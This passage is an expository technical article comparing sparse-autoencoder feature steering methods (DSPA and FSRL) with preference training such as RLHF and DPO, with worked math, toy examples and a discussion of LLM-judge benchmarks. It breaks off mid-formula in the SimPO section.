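# Steering with sparse autoencoder features as a substitute for preference training

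## Preference training and feature edits: the background

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, or word-piece, in a great deal of text. That training alone does not make it a good assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists untruthful, toxic and unhelpful answers among the results, and attributes them to the training objective, since predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. Developers therefore train the model again, on judgements about which of two answers is better. Preference training is any method that uses such judgements to change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in its first training.

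Another way to change what a model writes is to keep its weights fixed and alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each next token. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) proposed doing this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Raising or lowering chosen features is called feature steering, and they offered it as a cheaper alternative to preference training that also leaves a record of what it changed. Whether it can replace preference training is unsettled. The direct evidence comes from models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters, while the largest model of Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had 175 billion.

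### From preference triples to new weights

A preference triple consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Sometimes a person compares the answers, but in UltraFeedback, the public dataset from which Wedgwood and colleagues took their triples, GPT-4 does. For each instruction, the makers of the dataset picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which gave 255,864 answers in all, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the usual way to turn these scores into triples, which is to choose the answer with the highest overall score and draw the rejected one at random from the other three. A rejected answer may therefore be nearly as good as the chosen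 one or far worse, and the triple does not record which. GPT-4's ratings are at least a usable substitute for human ones. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a model trained only on these ratings predicted human preferences more accurately than competing open-source models did, by over 6.3 percent on average.

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations instead of triples. Each demonstration is a prompt with one good answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the demonstrated text. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for their labelling work and fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts. Preference training typically starts from a model that has gone through this step. "Base model" often means a model that has only been pretrained to predict text, but Wedgwood and colleagues use the term for a model they had already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, a collection of example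 dialogues. Any improvement over their base model is therefore measured against a model that can already hold a conversation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two stages. A separate network, the reward model, first learns to give each answer a number $r(x,y)$ so that chosen answers come out higher than rejected ones. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the choices:

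$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time. The language model then writes its own answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty with strength $\beta$ grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model. Without it, the model could drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement learning. Their labellers preferred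 the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure is complicated, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a poorly trained reward model can spoil every step that depends on it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. The penalised objective of RLHF has a known best solution, in which the ideal model $\pi^*$ reweights the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the exponential of the reward:

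$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer, so it is too expensive to estimate in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that the language model can minimise on the triples directly:

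$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.

Wedgwood and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for their own Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) runs. If training with this value brings the log-ratio of a chosen answer to +2 and that of the rejected answer to −1, the model gives the chosen text about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected text about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.55$, down from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ before training, when both log-ratios were zero. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss about 0.85. The gradient would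 also have a larger weight, 0.57 instead of 0.43, because DPO weights each triple by how wrongly the model currently orders it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

These log-ratios are totals over a whole answer. A shift of +2 spread evenly over 200 tokens makes each token about 1% more likely than before, so very small changes at each token can add up to a visible change in manner. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.55, although both answers have become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also much simpler to run. It is therefore the natural method to compare with feature steering, which is meant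 to be simpler still.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Feature steering acts on the residual stream, the vector of a few thousand numbers that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, carries from layer to layer at every token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it, so changing the vector at layer 20 changes the input to every later layer. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?*, information moves only forwards through the text, so the vector at the word "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" cannot reflect the closing time. An edit at one token can affect later ones because later positions draw on earlier ones and the model conditions on what it has just written.

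The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret. On the usual hypothesis, called superposition, a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, so that a single coordinate takes part in many unrelated meanings. An SAE is an attempt to pull the directions apart. Its encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original:

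$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma_{\text{SAE}}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{SAE}}$ is the SAE's activation function, not the logistic curve above. Each feature has an activation value (its entry in $\mathbf{f}$) and a fixed direction in the model's activation space (its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$). Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder direction as a better guide to what a feature represents. They also caution that an SAE is not guaranteed to find every feature.

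Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$ while holding down the number of active features. Without the second demand the network would have no reason to prefer a few meaningful features to a smear over all of them. SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce it:

- The classic version, which Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, set out, applies a ReLU (negative values become zero) and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty makes it costly for a feature to be large as well as to be active.
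- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero and passes anything above it unchanged. The penalty then falls on the count of active features.
- TopK fixes the budget outright: it keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. A variant called BatchTopK spreads the budget over a batch of tokens, so that one token can have more active features than another.

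If the encoder computes 0.5, 1.2, −0.4 and 2.0 for four features, ReLU keeps the three positive values active, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.7 keeps 1.2 and 2.0, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only 2.0. Wedgwood and colleagues used JumpReLU SAEs on Google's Gemma-2 models and BatchTopK SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each with about 16,000 features. In the SAEs that Ferrao and colleagues used, an average of 73 features were active at once for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 130 for the 9-billion-parameter one.

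### Editing a feature

A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream can illustrate an edit. Suppose the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no biases. Suppose also that the activation is $\mathbf{h}$ = (3.1, 1.1) and the encoder returns $\mathbf{f}$ = (2, 0, 1.5). The decoder then produces 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2). The reconstruction error, which is the activation minus this output, is (0.2, −0.1).

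Suppose we ablate the third feature by lowering its activation from 1.5 to 0.5. We can write this change back into the model in two ways. One is to decode the edited list and replace the model's original activation with the result, which gives 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4). The other is to decode only the difference, −1 × (0.6, 0.8), and add it to the model's original activation, which gives (3.1 − 0.6, 1.1 − 0.8) = (2.5, 0.3).

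The two results differ by exactly the reconstruction error, and the gap does not shrink with the edit. Under replacement, a program that changes no feature at all still moves the activation from (3.1, 1.1) to (2.9, 1.2), so whatever the SAE fails to capture disappears from the model at every token, at some cost to its performance. Under the additive method, no edit means no change. Jørgensen and Hansen describe their procedure differently, as computing the reconstruction error first, decoding the edited features and adding the error back, but the algebra is the same:

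$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}(\mathbf{f}') + \big(\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}(\mathbf{f})\big) = \mathbf{h} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f}).$$

Wedgwood and colleagues use the right-hand side, and Ferrao and colleagues also add a decoded correction to an otherwise intact activation. A comparison between steering and preference training should not count the replacement method's losses against steering unless the experiment used that method.

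The size of the edit also needs a rule. In the DSPA experiments, an ablation can lower a feature's activation only to zero, so asking for a reduction of 4 in the toy example would remove only 1.5. Augmenting a feature raises its activation, which has no such natural limit. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp a feature, setting it to a fixed value at every token regardless of its previous value. They tried values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each feature.

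Clamping is an example of static steering, which uses the same instruction for every input. In dynamic steering, the edit depends on the prompt or the current token. DSPA selects features for each prompt, while Ferrao and colleagues train a small add-on network that computes edits from each activation.

Static steering does not require an SAE at all. Representation engineering, an older approach, works with dense steering vectors, and the simplest of these comes from subtraction. One runs the model on many chosen and rejected answers, averages the activations at some layer over each group, and takes the difference:

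$$\mathbf{v} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h} \text{ on chosen answers}) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h} \text{ on rejected answers}).$$

While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation. The vector is called "dense" because it isn't limited to a few features. Averaging also discards whatever depends on the prompt. If chosen answers to coding questions differ from rejected ones by (2, 0), and chosen replies to a bereaved user differ by (0, 2), the mean difference over equal numbers of both is (1, 1), which matches neither. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that their construction reduces to this kind of vector if it ignores the prompt and steers along a single dense direction. The crudest form of feature steering, which adds a fixed multiple of one decoder column to every activation, also reduces to this kind of vector. In that case, the SAE provides only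 a way to find the direction and perhaps a label for it.

### What a judge score measures

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers ask another language model to give each answer a rating, called a judge score. The comparison between steering and preference training relies mostly on two benchmarks that use judge scores.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge scores each of the 160 replies out of ten, and the final score is the average. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while Wedgwood and colleagues used GPT-4o. Absolute scores are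 likely to vary with the judge, so they can't safely be compared across papers.

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, to test whether GPT-4's verdicts match human ones. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties and inconsistent verdicts are included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement approached 100% when one model was much better than the other, but was about 70% when the two were close. GPT-4 is therefore least dependable as a judge when models are close in quality, as a steered model and a DPO-trained version of the same model often will be.

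Some of the errors are systematic. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, but in 3 of 20 when it had its own worked solution for comparison. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that MT-Bench combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score and largely neglects safety.

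In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions. The judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, is the win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%. Win rates are notoriously sensitive to answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told one GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They correct for length by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then setting the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. With this correction, asking for detail instead of concision raised the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the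 correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is only partial, since changing the requested length in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

The choice of judge matters as much as the correction. Wedgwood and colleagues used a judge built on Llama-3-70B, which is far cheaper than GPT-4. According to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, this judge agrees with the human majority 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single human does (65.7%). But when two answers differ clearly in length, it picks the longer one with a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for humans, and the benchmark's developers recommend judges below about 0.7. They also advise against basing decisions about a model's release on AlpacaEval, since judges may favour style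 over factual accuracy and the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause. Because the score reflects one particular model's judgement of style and substance together, it is an awkward measure for a method that might work mainly by changing a model's style.

Whether feature edits can replace preference training depends on four questions, and a method could do well on one and badly on another. Do steered models answer as well as preference-trained ones? How many triples and how much computing does steering save, once the work of supplying a suitable SAE is counted? DPO changes the model's weights, whereas steering produces a list of edited features for every token. What can an observer learn from that list? And since a feature's direction may overlap with much else that the model uses, what do the edits damage besides the behaviour they were meant to change?

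## The case for replacement: edits chosen for each prompt

Preference training requires a training run and changes the weights in ways that are hard to read. A dense steering vector avoids both problems and can be switched off, but it pushes every answer in the same direction. Wedgwood and colleagues argue that using one edit in every context can make open-ended answers worse. A fixed set of SAE features is easier to inspect than a dense vector, but it is also the same for every prompt, so it brings in signals unrelated to the conversation. Their method, Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (DSPA), looks up a new set of features for every prompt and edits them only at tokens where they are already active.

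DSPA needs no training to choose its edits. It counts how often features occur in chosen and rejected answers, stores the differences in a table, and uses the table to choose edits for each prompt. Ferrao and colleagues also adapt their edits to the context, but they train a network to choose them. With DSPA, Wedgwood and colleagues raised MT-Bench scores above the base model's on all three of their models and matched DPO on the smallest. On the two larger models, they kept most of the gain with only 250 preference triples.

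Wedgwood and colleagues call the method a competitive, lightweight alternative to DPO, but deny that it beats DPO in every case. They also warn against using it in place of safety training, refusal policies or content filters, so it could replace at most the part of preference training that improves ordinary answers. In the March abstract, they reported that it used up to 4.47 times less alignment computation than RAHF-SCIT, a two-stage fine-tuning method. In the revised abstract, they replaced the number with "a fraction of the compute".

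### Two autoencoders

DSPA uses one SAE to read the prompt and another to edit the answer. The features that best describe a request may not be the best ones for controlling the reply. For example, a feature for "this is a question about code" is useful for choosing an edit, but raising or lowering it while the model writes might do little to the wording. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore place the input SAE at an early-to-middle layer and the output SAE at a later one, following Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found that late-layer features have more causal influence on what a model generates.

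| Model | Layers in the model | Layer of the input SAE | Layer of the output SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 7 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 9 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9 | 18 |

In the Gemma models, the edit is made only a few layers before the model picks its next token. It can easily change the choice of words, but it comes too late to alter most of the computation behind them, and it affects later tokens mostly through the text the model has already written. In Qwen3-8B, the output SAE sits only halfway through the layers, so the layer that the general description calls "late" is not late in that model.

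### Building the conditional-difference map

The first step is to measure how much of a text each feature covers. For input feature $i$ and a prompt $x$ of $T_x$ tokens, the activation density is the fraction of tokens at which the feature is active:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{\text{number of prompt tokens where } f_i > 0}{T_x}.$$

A feature that is active on 10 of 40 prompt tokens has a density of 0.25. For each output feature $j$ in the output SAE, the density $\tilde\rho_j(x,y)$ is calculated in the same way over the tokens of an answer $y$. The model reads the prompt followed by the chosen answer, then the prompt followed by the rejected one, rather than writing answers itself, and the program records which features are active.

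Next, the program turns each input density into a yes-or-no gate. It finds the $p$th percentile $\tau_i$ of the feature's density over all prompts in the dataset and sets $g_i(x) = 1$ if $\rho_i(x) \ge \tau_i$, and 0 otherwise. An open gate means that the feature covers an unusually large part of this prompt by its own standards. The conditional-difference map $\mathbf{A}$ is then an average over the $N$ triples:

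$$\mathbf{A}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\tilde\rho_j(x_k, y_k^+) - \tilde\rho_j(x_k, y_k^-)\big].$$

A negative entry means that, on prompts that open gate $i$, output feature $j$ is active on more of the tokens in rejected answers than in chosen ones.

Suppose there are two gates, one for questions about code and one for messages from people in distress. Suppose also that there are three output features, for small talk, technical terms and offers of further help. Four triples give these chosen-minus-rejected differences:

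| Triple | Code gate | Distress gate | Small talk | Technical terms | Offers of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The code gate is open in triples 1 and 2, so its entry for small talk is (−0.20 − 0.10)/4 = −0.075. Its full row is (−0.075, 0.025, 0.0125), and the distress gate's row is (0, −0.05, 0.025). If the program may ablate one feature, it ablates small talk for a question about code and technical terms for a person in distress.

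A static method would average the differences over all four triples, which gives (−0.05, −0.025, 0.025), and would suppress small talk everywhere, including in triples 3 and 4, where the chosen answers contained slightly more of it than the rejected ones. DSPA is meant to avoid this kind of error. In the experiments, a fixed feature set lowered the open-ended scores of all three models.

Density measures how often a feature is active and ignores how strongly, so a feature that is twice as strong in chosen answers but equally frequent gets an entry of zero in the map. Density also depends on answer length. Suppose a feature for opening phrases is active on the first five tokens of every answer. Its density is 0.05 in a rejected answer of 100 tokens and 0.025 in a chosen answer of 200. The difference of −0.025 counts towards ablating the feature, although both answers open in the same way.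 If chosen answers tend to be longer, features for openings will look less desirable than they are.

If a feature is absent from more than $p$ percent of prompts, its threshold is zero, so every prompt meets it and the gate is always open. The feature's row then becomes the average over all triples, which is the information a static method would use. Unless the code handles zero thresholds separately, an input feature for an unusual topic adds nothing specific to prompts about that topic.

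With about 16,000 features in each SAE, the full map has roughly 268 million entries. Wedgwood and colleagues set the small entries to zero, which cuts the memory the map needs by 99.8%. They could do this because the large entries fall in few columns. Across all rows of the Gemma-2-9B map, the 16 most negative entries per row involve only 83 distinct output features, and the 16 most positive involve 76. (These counts are for SAEs that they had fine-tuned on dialogue; the original SAEs gave 186 and 183.) When they generated answers to all the first-turn MT-Bench questions, every feature that the program ablated was one of the 83.

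So the program lowers 16 of about 83 features, and which 16 depends on the prompt. The edits can still vary a lot, since two random draws of 16 would share only about three features. But the pool is much smaller than an SAE with 16,000 features might suggest, and the edits use the same few dozen features for coding questions, travel blogs and everything else.

### From the map to an edited token

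When a new prompt arrives, the program computes the density of every input feature and keeps the 32 highest. It adds up their rows in the map to get one score per output feature:

$$\mathbf{s}(x) = \mathbf{A}^{\top}\hat g(x),$$

where $\hat g(x)$ is 1 for the 32 selected input features and 0 for the rest. The 16 output features with the lowest scores form the set to ablate. The 16 with the highest scores could form a set to augment, but the main experiments only ablate. In the toy example, a prompt that selects both input features gets the scores (−0.075, −0.025, 0.0375), so with room for one edit the program again lowers small talk.

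Unlike a gate, which compares a feature with its own usual density, the lookup compares features with each other. A feature that is active on most tokens of most prompts will therefore rank among the top 32 nearly every time. Such features probably take many of the 32 places, which would make the lists for different prompts more alike than the word "dynamic" implies.

The list stays fixed while the model answers the prompt, but the edits change from token to token. At position $t$ the program runs the output SAE and finds $M_t$, the largest activation of any output feature at that token. It then lowers each active feature $j$ on the list by a fraction $\alpha$ of that maximum, stopping at zero:

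$$\tilde f'_{t,j} = \max\{\tilde f_{t,j} - \alpha M_t,\; 0\}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{out}}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{\text{out}}_t + \tilde W_{\text{dec}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}}'_t - \tilde{\mathbf{f}}_t).$$

Wedgwood and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Suppose the toy program is lowering small talk, and at one token the three output features have activations of 12, 0 and 40. The step is 0.2 times the maximum activation, or 0.2 × 40 = 8, so small talk drops from 12 to 4. The program decodes this change of −8 and adds the result to the model's activation. If small talk had started at zero, the program would have made no change at that token.

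Scaling by $M_t$ keeps the edit in proportion to the overall size of the activations. DSPA removes a listed feature completely when its activation is below a fifth of the maximum, but reduces it by only a fifth when it is the strongest feature at that token. This makes the method gentle, but it might also leave unwanted behaviour in place where that behaviour is most pronounced.

### What the theory supports

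Wedgwood and colleagues call the procedure heuristic and then give conditions under which it is a sensible one. Write $\Delta\tilde\rho$ for the vector of density differences in a triple. Their first assumption is that, for a given prompt, its expected value has the form

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\tilde\rho \mid x] = c\,\Sigma\,\beta(x).$$

Here $\beta(x)$ holds the preference weights, which measure how much each output feature counts for or against an answer to this prompt. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes which features tend to occur together, and $c$ is a positive constant. On its own, this equation can fit any data, because one could set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix and let $\beta(x)$ be whatever difference the data contain. The full version in the appendix adds the restriction that chosen and rejected answers must vary around their own averages with the same covariance $\Sigma$.

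The second assumption, additive gating, is much stronger. Each gate has a fixed template of preference weights, and the weights for a prompt are the sum of the templates of its open gates. If the templates are the columns of a matrix $B$, then $\beta(x) = B\,g(x)$. Suppose people dislike small talk in answers about code and like it in answers to someone in distress. Under this assumption, a distressed programmer's preferences must be the sum of the two. The assumption would fail if the two conditions interacted, so that the programmer wanted something that neither group wants alone.

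The factorization theorem follows in a few steps. Since $\mathbf{A}^{\top}$ is the average of $\Delta\tilde\rho\, g(x)^{\top}$, substituting both assumptions gives

$$\mathbf{A}^{\top} = \mathbb{E}\big[c\,\Sigma\,B\,g(x)\,g(x)^{\top}\big] = c\,\Sigma\,B\,M, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,g(x)^{\top}\big].$$

The matrix $M$ records how often each pair of gates opens together. The map therefore contains the preference templates, but in a distorted form. $\Sigma$ blurs them across output features that occur together, and $M$ blurs them across gates that open together. The second distortion arises because the map doesn't correct for the overlap between gates, as regression does when it estimates the separate effects of correlated predictors.

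In the toy data, the code gate opens in half the triples, the distress gate in three quarters, and both in one quarter. Multiplying the map by the inverse of $M$ undoes the mixing between gates:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1}\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.18 & 0.10 & 0.01 \\ 0.06 & -0.10 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected rows add up to (−0.12, 0, 0.04), close to the difference of (−0.10, 0, 0.05) in triple 2, where both gates were open, so the toy data are nearly additive. For a prompt that opens both gates, the correction moves the score for technical terms from −0.025 to zero. A program that used the raw scores and was allowed two ablations would suppress technical terms, even though the two templates cancel exactly for technical terms.

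Inverting $M$ for 16,000 gates is impractical, but Wedgwood and colleagues point out that one could do it for just the selected input features. They also bound how far other gates can contaminate a row, and argue that the contamination stays limited when prompt features activate roughly independently, but independence is not enough. If every gate opened on 10% of prompts, independently of the others, about 1,600 would be open on a typical prompt, and each would add its template to the row. Their bound sums the sizes of all these contributions, weighted by how often the gates open together, so it guarantees little with that many gates.

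In that case, each row, divided by how often its gate opens, would be almost exactly the gate's own template plus the average difference over all triples. That average is the same in every row, and it is what a static method would use. DSPA would then be a blend of static and prompt-specific steering, which may help explain why so few output features dominate the map.

The other main result concerns the choice of features to ablate. It assumes that ablating a set of $k$ features lowers the density of each by the same small amount $\delta$ and leaves all others unchanged, and that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of its densities, with weights $\beta(x)$. The expected gain from ablating a set $S$ is then

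$$-\delta \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j(x),$$

and the best choice is the $k$ features with the lowest weights. Given the assumptions, this is just a matter of sorting. It offers no guidance on how large $k$ should be, and if fewer than $k$ weights are negative, the rule ablates features that improve the answer.

DSPA also ranks features by scores that estimate a mixed version of $\Sigma\beta(x)$, whereas the theorem ranks them by $\beta(x)$. Suppose small talk has a weight of −1 and exclamation marks have a weight of 0, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Then $\Sigma\beta$ is (−1, −0.8), and exclamation marks look almost as harmful as small talk only because the two tend to occur together. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge this and note that multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ before sorting, called whitening, might improve the results.

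Wedgwood and colleagues leave both corrections, de-mixing the gates and whitening the features, to future work. If overlap between gates and features limits DSPA, the corrections should raise its scores, though they might also amplify noise in the estimates. The proofs assume that preferences add up gate by gate, and the factorization theorem depends on this. The theory therefore describes what the map would contain under certain conditions but gives little reason to expect that steering with the map will work, so the case for DSPA depends on experiments.

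### Choosing layers, direction and strength

Wedgwood and colleagues tested the main design choices on the two Gemma models. They scored the answers on MT-Bench with GPT-OSS-120B, which is much cheaper than GPT-4o, the judge they used for their main results. GPT-OSS-120B generally gave lower scores, so the scores from these experiments are comparable only with each other.

They first varied the layers of the two SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the input layer mattered more than the output layer. Reading the prompt at layer 7 worked best, while output layer 24 was only marginally better than the alternatives. They chose layer 24 partly because features in late layers are more likely to be interpretable. On Gemma-2-9B, both choices mattered, particularly when the program augmented features as well as ablating them. The best pair was input layer 9 and output layer 39, which supports reading early and editing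 late in the larger model.

Ablation was more reliable than augmentation. Augmenting alone gave poor results on both models. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating alone was consistently the best of the three modes. On Gemma-2-9B, combining the two beat ablating alone for some pairs of layers, including the pair the paper adopted. The paper used ablation alone throughout for consistency, so its Gemma-2-9B results do not come from the best setting it found.

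The top-k theorem does not predict this asymmetry. If an answer's value is a weighted sum of feature densities, increasing the best features should help as much as decreasing the worst. But DSPA augments a feature only where it is already active, which makes it stronger without making it more frequent. Ablation removes a feature from tokens and so lowers its density, which is what the map measures.

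Among the numbers of edited features that Wedgwood and colleagues tried, 16 gave the best score on both models. The effect of the strength $\alpha$ depended on the mode. High values sharply reduced quality when the program both augmented and ablated features. With ablation alone, they reduced quality modestly on Gemma-2-9B and had hardly any effect on Gemma-2-2B. Wedgwood and colleagues relate this difference to the floor at zero, which limits ablation but not augmentation. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and all 16 features active, augmentation adds a total of 3.2 times the token's largest activation, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles that amount. The best $\alpha$ was 0.2 for ablation alone on Gemma-2-2B and for the combined mode on Gemma-2-9B.

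The insensitivity to $\alpha$ is a practical advantage, since a user of ablation-only DSPA can misjudge the strength without ruining the answers. The choice of SAE mattered more. On Gemma-2-9B, SAEs fine-tuned on dialogue did clearly better than the original ones whenever DSPA ablated features, but fine-tuning them adds a training step to a method that is appealing partly because it avoids one.

These experiments also complicate the comparison with DPO. Wedgwood and colleagues chose DSPA's settings by their MT-Bench scores, then used MT-Bench, with a different judge, for one of their two headline comparisons. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so some of DSPA's advantage may come from settings that happen to suit those questions. They did only a limited search over DPO's settings and acknowledge that more tuning might improve it. AlpacaEval is a cleaner test because they didn't use it in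 the design experiments. DSPA scored higher than the base model on AlpacaEval for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, but lower for Gemma-2-9B.

Qwen3-8B tests whether DSPA's settings transfer to a model that the design experiments did not include. DSPA used the strength, feature counts and ablation-only rule from the Gemma models and still improved on the base model on both benchmarks, but DPO improved on it by considerably more. The output SAE was halfway up the model and there was no search over layers, so it is unclear whether that gap reflects a limit of the method or a poor choice of layer.

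## The case for learned feature edits as a way to study preference training

DSPA selects its edits by counting features in chosen and rejected answers. Ferrao and colleagues instead learn the edits through preference training. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes the language model and its SAE and trains a small network, the adapter, to edit feature activations so that chosen answers become more likely than rejected ones. A bad habit such as flattery is hard to trace through the billions of weights that ordinary preference training changes, but the adapter, like DSPA, produces a list of its edits. If both kinds of training use the same data and loss, that list might show what ordinary preference training rewards.

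They therefore offer FSRL mainly as a diagnostic tool. An earlier version of their paper states that it does not aim to match full fine-tuning. In the current version, the steered models write much worse answers than the unsteered ones.

### The adapter and its loss

Ferrao and colleagues worked with the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and placed the adapter at layer 12 in both. It reads the activation $\mathbf{h}$ and computes one number per SAE feature, which then passes through a soft threshold:

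$$\mathbf{v} = \psi(W_a\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_a), \qquad \psi(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \tau,\, 0).$$

The threshold sets outputs between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ to zero and pulls the rest towards zero by $\tau$. The program adds $\mathbf{v}$ to the feature activations, raises any negative result to zero, and writes the change back while preserving the reconstruction error. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the adapter computes 0.5, −0.05 and −0.8 for three features, the edits are 0.4, 0 and −0.7. Features that started at 0, 2 and 0.3 then end at 0.4, 2 and 0. The adapter switched on the first feature, which was inactive, and DSPA never does this.

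Training also penalises the total size of the edits to keep their number down. An early design could only raise features and edited 930 on average. A second could also lower them and edited 360. The current design adds the floor at zero, uses a different SAE, and edits 95, which is still more than the 73 features active on average in the SAE itself.

Despite the name, the model writes no answers during training. The adapter learns from the fixed triples of UltraFeedback through Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). For one triple the loss is

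$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

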